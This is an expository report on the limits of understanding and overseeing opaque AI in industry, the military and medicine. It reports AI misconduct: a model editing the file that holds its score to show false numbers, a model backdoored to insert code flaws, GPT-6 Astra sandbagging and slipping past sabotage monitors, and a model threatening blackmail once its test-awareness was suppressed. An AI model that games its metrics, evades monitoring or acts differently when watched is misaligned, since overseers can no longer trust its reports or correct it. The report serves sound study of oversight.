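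Armed forces have an extra reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knows the conditions in which a recognition system fails can create them. But secrecy leaves legislators and outside experts with little information for judging these systems. For example, the false-alarm rate of Ukraine's Avengers platform is unpublished.

### What interpretability research can show

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal calculations. Researchers test an explanation by changing those calculations and seeing whether the output changes as they predicted. Without this test, they cannot tell whether a pattern inside the model causes an output or merely accompanies it.

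In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* identified, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The researchers could then list which patterns were active at any moment. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

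The method can also expose misconduct. In a test before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while the model wrote the false numbers.

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The method, which Anthropic describes as approximate, finds only concepts that match a single *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. A more serious limit for industry is that well-practised skills mostly do not rely on these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish. A routine estimate of bearing wear may well be closer to continuing the passage than to solving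 the spider riddle. The method also would not work on a sensor model that produces no words, because it depends on searching the model's vocabulary.

Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

Barez and colleagues consider it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was present, but that does not mean they could remove the behaviour. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether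 tools for explaining AI are adequate for physical plants.

### Written reasoning

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers use other software to scan this text for signs of misconduct. The text is itself one of the model's outputs, not a direct record of how it reached its answer. The model calculates with lists of numbers and turns only some of the results into words.

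Anthropic researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Claude's internal patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active, but its output contained only the sentence, so anyone monitoring the text would have missed the arithmetic.

A model's written reasoning is still useful. A model can do only a limited amount of work in one pass through its layers, and writing steps down lets it do more. Long and difficult tasks are therefore more likely than short ones to leave written evidence. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's coverage of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

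When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's safety documentation calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

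These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it evades them in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but to the extent that the flags depend on reading the chain of thought, they become weaker evidence as the chain of thought becomes less informative.

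The trend could continue for reasons unrelated to concealment. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which send data through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune they mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not think it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

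### Whether testing can replace understanding

People could judge an AI system by its results without fully understanding it, as with lithium, by running it many times and counting the failures. (Judging systems by results alone is also how people lose control in Paul Christiano's scenario.) This kind of testing works well for many uses, but how well depends on how rare the failures need to be.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would get through it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

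(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so the testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

A plant can easily test how reliably a robot puts brackets in a tray, and nobody needs to understand the robot's model to run the test. To show that the robot drops fewer than one bracket in a thousand, the plant needs 3,000 successful attempts in a row, which takes 50 hours at one attempt a minute.

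If a controller's failure could kill people, the plant's operators might want less than one failure per million hours. If each hour counts as a trial, they would need to test the controller for three million hours without a failure to show this, or about 342 years on one machine. If the controller fails once during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Testing many machines at once helps a great deal, because a thousand identical machines can accumulate three million hours in 125 days. But the machines must be tested under the full range of conditions that the system will face, in the right proportions, and their failures must be independent. A test run during a mild summer provides no evidence about a severe winter. If all the machines go through the same heatwave, the test covers only one heatwave, however many machines are running.

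Conditions can also change after the test. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of *model drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate because new data no longer resembles the data it learned from. Changes to a production process can cause this. The experiment with the two years is an extreme case, because three million flawless trials with 2023 in the prompt would not have shown what the model did when the prompt said 2024.

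A language model may behave differently because its inputs look like a test. In a staged scenario involving blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well, but Anthropic found that the model's internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the material. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this.

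An update to the model also weakens the result, because the testers measured a version that is no longer in use. *From Interpretability to Control*, a 2026 review of a series of research workshops, reports a proof that a model can pass every safety test and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training step. The proof does not show that most updates do this, but testers cannot assume that the old result still holds. If a vendor updates its controller every month, a plant would need more than 4,100 machines to collect three million hours before the next version arrived, and it would then have no time left to use the result.

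Engineers can partly avoid this problem by requiring less reliability from the model and adding a failsafe. Suppose the failsafe catches all but one in a thousand of the model's dangerous failures. The model can then fail as often as once in a thousand hours, and confirming that it fails no more often takes 3,000 hours of testing, or 125 days on one machine. The failsafe needs about 3,000 trials. This is far less testing than the model would need without a failsafe, but it is enough only if the failsafe does not fail for the same reason as the model. To establish that, someone has to understand at least how the two are connected.

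### Experience or readable models

People disagree about what this opacity means for high-stakes uses. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment, the right training and at least a basic knowledge of what the system does. They focus on soldiers, who already train to make decisions that no rulebook fully covers. In their example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard checks the video and sees no weapon. The guard can catch the mistake without knowing why the system made it. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a limited resource, which suggests that people should save it for decisions that need it.

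*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares users of such systems to handlers of working dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but can learn what the dog does well and what causes it to make mistakes, and remains responsible for what happens. Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles very reliably without accounting for nearby civilians, so a good record of hits would not be enough to decide whether a commander should rely on it.

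This seems right about errors that people can see and have time to correct, but less so about rare ones, because the testing bound applies to experience as much as to formal tests. An operator who has spent 2,000 hours a year beside a system for ten years without a serious failure can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 6,700 hours. A handler's knowledge of a dog also stays useful for longer than an operator's knowledge of a system, because a software update can change the system overnight. Wood and Rebera accept that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control, since the person may be too slow or may defer to the machine. They also recognise that the guard can no longer check the recognition software's output if the same software is in a weapon that fires by itself.

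The opposing view is that high-stakes uses need models that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. Its supporters distrust explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model, because these are separate from the model's calculation and can be wrong. For example, one robot's attention followed an object while its arm went elsewhere. With a readable model, the calculation itself is the explanation, so an operator can find a reason to reject an output before learning one from experience.

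The usual objection to readable models is that they cannot do some of the jobs people want AI for. Nobody has written a short list of rules that finds a truck in drone video. A *concept bottleneck model* is a partial compromise. It must first express its findings in terms that people chose, and only then can it produce a result. For the turbine, it might first report "casing hot" and "vibration rising", then combine these with a simple formula. The step from the thermal image to "casing hot" would remain opaque, but a technician could check that finding with a thermometer.

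The choice therefore depends on the job. If a dozen sensor readings are enough to predict a bearing failure, a plant should start with a readable model and replace it only if an opaque one proves clearly better in tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to explore interpretable models where possible. Recognising objects in video often requires an opaque model, so the case for using one has to rest on its test record, tight limits on where it operates, and a person who can still stop it. If a drone loses its radio link 100 kilometres behind the front, its operator can no longer stop it.

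## Why human approval often fails to catch errors

Organisations that use opaque AI for serious work often promise that a person will approve each output before it takes effect. This protects against the system's mistakes only if the person notices them, which requires more than the option to reject an output.

Suppose software in a grid control room wrongly recommends opening a switch. To catch the error, the operator needs time, the authority to refuse, evidence that doesn't come from the same software, such as a separate simulation of the power flows, and the skill to interpret that evidence. She also has to be paying attention when the bad recommendation arrives, perhaps after two hundred good ones. Her authority to refuse is of little use if her manager counts every delay against her. Even if one of these conditions is missing, she can still approve every recommendation, and each will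 be recorded as checked by a person.

### What reviewers lack

Reviewers often lack independent information because the software selects what they see. Human-factors researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Approval can catch only errors of commission, so it will not reveal missile launchers that Maven fails to mark. People also defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on AI in medical education.

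Experience reduces these errors but does not prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They could see both the image and a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

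The experimenters made up the suggestions, and a hospital would soon drop a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. But rarer errors could be even harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Human approval often fails to catch errors partly because people monitor automated systems too little, a tendency called *complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. Similarly, the review found that automation bias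 affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

Time pressure has a less obvious effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the figure was above a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected 29 of their own errors but abandoned 38 correct judgments, so the advice left them slightly worse off on this measure. They abandoned correct judgments about 7 per cent of the time with or without time pressure, but time pressure made the resulting errors larger. (The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93 per cent of its mistakes.)

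Freedom to refuse is hard to study in a laboratory, because volunteers lose little by saying no. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, is a more useful case. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, described it in a 2026 opinion article for Military Times. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing P dozens of times a day or more. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. The manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible and hospitals dismissed the possibility of machine error, so an operator who refused to continue would have had to argue with both.

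### Experiments on aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

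After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, 25 per cent of the time. The rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of what looks like bias may be lack of skill.

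Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft was visible enough to check, the cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group followed it 18.2 per cent of the time. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

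This is encouraging, but it does not refute the 2010 review's claim about training. People are not assigned to West Point at random, and the cadets took the test three years later than the public did. The cadets still followed some wrong advice after years of military education. Both groups also answered before they saw the advice, an advantage that a person approving a finished recommendation does not have.

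Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. The figure is probably far too high. It comes from 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

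Other studies differ on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real jobs found weak evidence or none, although the mammogram experiment is an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effect persists with new AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

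*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that checked whether doctors were directly copying a chatbot's assessments. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. But the test did not measure whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

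### When review makes results worse

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors stops 6 of them and lets 14 through. This is better than having no reviewer, provided she never refuses a correct recommendation. But if she refuses 2 per cent of the 980 correct ones, she adds about 20 mistakes.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations refused | All mistakes |
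|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 30% of errors and refuses nothing correct | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Catches 30% of errors and refuses 2% of correct recommendations | 14 | about 20 | about 34 |
| Catches 90% of errors and refuses 2% of correct recommendations | 2 | about 20 | about 22 |

Even the excellent reviewer in the last row makes more mistakes than the system would make alone. This does not mean that she is useless, because the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she refuses. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and *R* the loss from refusing a correct one. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review is worthwhile when

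*c* × *e* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *R*

For the reviewer who catches 30 per cent, this means *L* must be more than about 3.3 times *R*. If a wrong switching decision could cause a blackout and refusing a good one causes a ten-minute delay, she is well worth having. In air defence the two losses can be similar, because a crew that ignores a real missile may die.

Improving the system makes the reviewer's job harder. If only 2 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer stops 0.6 errors on average and still refuses about 20 correct recommendations, so *L* has to be about 33 times *R* for her review to be worthwhile. She will probably also object less once she learns how often her objections are mistaken. Even with 20 errors per 1,000, only about 6 of her 26 refusals are justified.

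An organisation can reduce the harm by treating a refusal as a request for a closer look, so that a second person examines only the 26 refused recommendations. Having a second person approve all 1,000 recommendations is less efficient. Two reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of the errors will together catch 51 per cent if their misses are independent, but reviewers looking at the same screen are likely to miss many of the same things.

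### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI alone depends a lot on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

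People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance compared with the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Involving a person therefore added 40 mistakes per 1,000 reviews compared with using the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are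 good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same pattern appears with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on the subject, almost none of which were in the researchers' earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

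*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model did little to help the doctors, who may have rejected its advice when it was right or never asked for it.

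These experiments mostly measure average performance. A power company might accept a slightly worse average to avoid one disaster, and a reviewer who knows that a repair crew is working on the line could prevent that disaster even if the AI is better at everything else. But as models improve, the case for human review will depend more on what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't, because her general judgment will less often be better than the AI's.

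### The Patriot accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot software tracks objects in the sky and helps classify them as friendly or hostile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in these automated functions and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

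The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Judging by the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew had little chance of discovering the error. They had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats and had not prepared them well for false alarms. They believed a missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

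Human operators can also reject a machine's output when it is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that simply told crews to distrust the software would not have saved these passengers, although it would have helped in 2003.

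### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom officers could then approve as bombing targets. In 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, quote an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

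The Israeli military rejected this account, telling the press in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

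These accounts conflict less than they seem. An officer could spend 20 seconds on a target because commanders had decided the system's output needed little checking, whatever the written directives required. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

Judging from the reported numbers, the pace also seems to have been partly a choice. Another officer said 36,000 targets were waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in 200 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about a month for 25 people working eight-hour days. An army could find 25 more analysts or approve fewer targets, though even ten minutes may be far too little time to decide whether to kill someone.

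Hill and Gerras expect this problem to get worse as AI speeds up war. They predict that when decisions arrive faster than people can make them, people will approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Each shortcut keeps a person formally in charge but reduces what that person knows. Their argument is mainly a forecast about high-intensity war, and its main real-world evidence is the officers' accounts of Lavender.

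### Whether to require approval at all

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human approval can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, so the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Legislators feel safe in allowing them, and vendors and agencies can blame the low-level employee who approved the decision.

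Green proposes that agencies justify in writing any algorithm they want to use in high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. His main examples are courts, police and welfare offices. Public review would be much harder to arrange for a targeting system whose error rates are secret.

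Hill and Gerras share his doubts about approval but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that weapons that kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to avoid harming people might make more compassionate choices than a person relying on an AI designed only to give advice. But a reviewer's failure to catch errors is not evidence that the system makes few. Removing a reviewer who catches 6 of 20 errors would let all 20 through.

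Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, but is more hopeful about fixing the problem. Armed forces control their own equipment testing, training and procedures, so they may be able to manage the problem better than companies can. She also points out that approval is sometimes the wrong job for a person. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the computer is more reliable, but they monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

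Green and Kahn disagree less than their titles suggest, since Green would allow human review where an agency could show that it works. The main question is whether good design can make review work often enough, and the evidence is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people are less likely to over-rely on AI if they must decide before seeing its answer. Explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the whole task, but otherwise they can increase misplaced trust. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they also receive training in AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task had better results than those that did not, but this comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused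 the improvement. Most experiments are also too short to show whether reviewers stay careful for years or keep the skills they need.

An organisation can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A utility could similarly insert wrong AI recommendations into a simulator or a training shift and count how many its operators catch. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The utility should also count how often operators refuse good advice, or it will reward people who refuse everything.

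Careful review uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Clicking through 1,000 recommendations at 20 seconds each takes under six hours, while spending ten minutes on each takes about 167. An operator at an electric utility who has to reach her own answer first is doing the job the software was bought to do. The utility could still require this for the few switching changes that might black out a city, and rely on automatic simulation to check the rest.

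## How people lose the ability to work without the system

An operator who can work out her own answer can check the software's answer and carry on if the software fails. But she learned to work out answers by doing the work, and the software now does most of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators then lose the skill, using examples from process plants and aircraft.

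### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that only someone who is already controlling the process can do this well.

When an experienced operator raises the temperature of a chemical reactor, he makes a few well-timed changes and it settles at the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the temperature swinging around the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have lost his skill and do the same. If the temperature starts to swing after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own adjustments. He probably had to take over because something unusual happened, so he also needs more skill than usual.

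An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. An automatic controller can also hide a gradual fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to correct.

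Suppose a system fails and hands control to a person once in every 5,000 operator hours. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year will have to take over in a real failure about once every 2.8 years. If failures come at random, about one operator in six will go five years without one. Failures also differ, and if there are ten equally common kinds, an operator will meet each kind about once in 28 years, which is most of a career.

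Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training. A finance director could easily see their success as a reason to spend less on it. Her paper draws on earlier experiments and does not measure how fast skills fade in working plants. She knew of one plant where the operators kept in practice by switching to manual control at night, without permission, when no managers were there.

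### Pilots

Airline pilots are a useful test case because they fly often but leave much of the work to automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulator with different automatic systems switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a navigation computer.

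The 16 pilots could still control the aircraft well. Only 2 of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but when the pilots flew arrivals that way, they strayed from just 1 of 48 assigned courses. They had somewhat more trouble holding the right speed.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate without the computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

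The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual automatic warning. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times.

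Among 16 volunteer pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. Following along with the automation may therefore help to preserve these skills, but this is only a correlation. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the pilots, so they could not separate what the pilots had forgotten from what they had never done well. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others, so practice was not an obvious remedy.

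The results are more worrying for control rooms than for cockpits, because grid operators rarely need manual skill but must keep track of a network and work out what should happen next.

### Doctors

It is less clear whether AI has a similar effect. Much of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI once they are used to it.

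*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

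This observational study cannot establish what caused the fall. Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but differences they had not recorded could still explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

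Even with the software on, doctors in the study found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the patients had changed, or the doctors had become less careful and the software only partly made up for it, so a simple loss of skill looks less likely. Three months is also a short time for people with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

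A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
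|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because when the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days.

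The Norwegian trial is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. AI also never improved those doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring because detection without AI did not decline over three years. But doctors tend to improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss.

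### People who are still learning

Someone who starts a career working with an AI system may never acquire the skill. Experiments suggest this depends a lot on how people use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster.

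Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a study of 211 people. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI. The gains were largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn.

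*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students who wrote programs with or without AI. On one task the AI group took 5.9 minutes and the others took 11.4. Right after the session, 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 per cent of the others. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Recalling a line is a crude measure of skill, but people who remember nothing of a program they wrote will probably be slow to repair it.

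Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among users who had reached either of two major international contests. Competitors cannot use AI in those contests, so the people who reach them may be those who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising.

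An employer may not notice that people are losing the ability to work without AI, because it sees the work they do with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a puzzle experiment in which people's scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they did after the researchers took it away. Without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Asking for help may not have caused this difference, since weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

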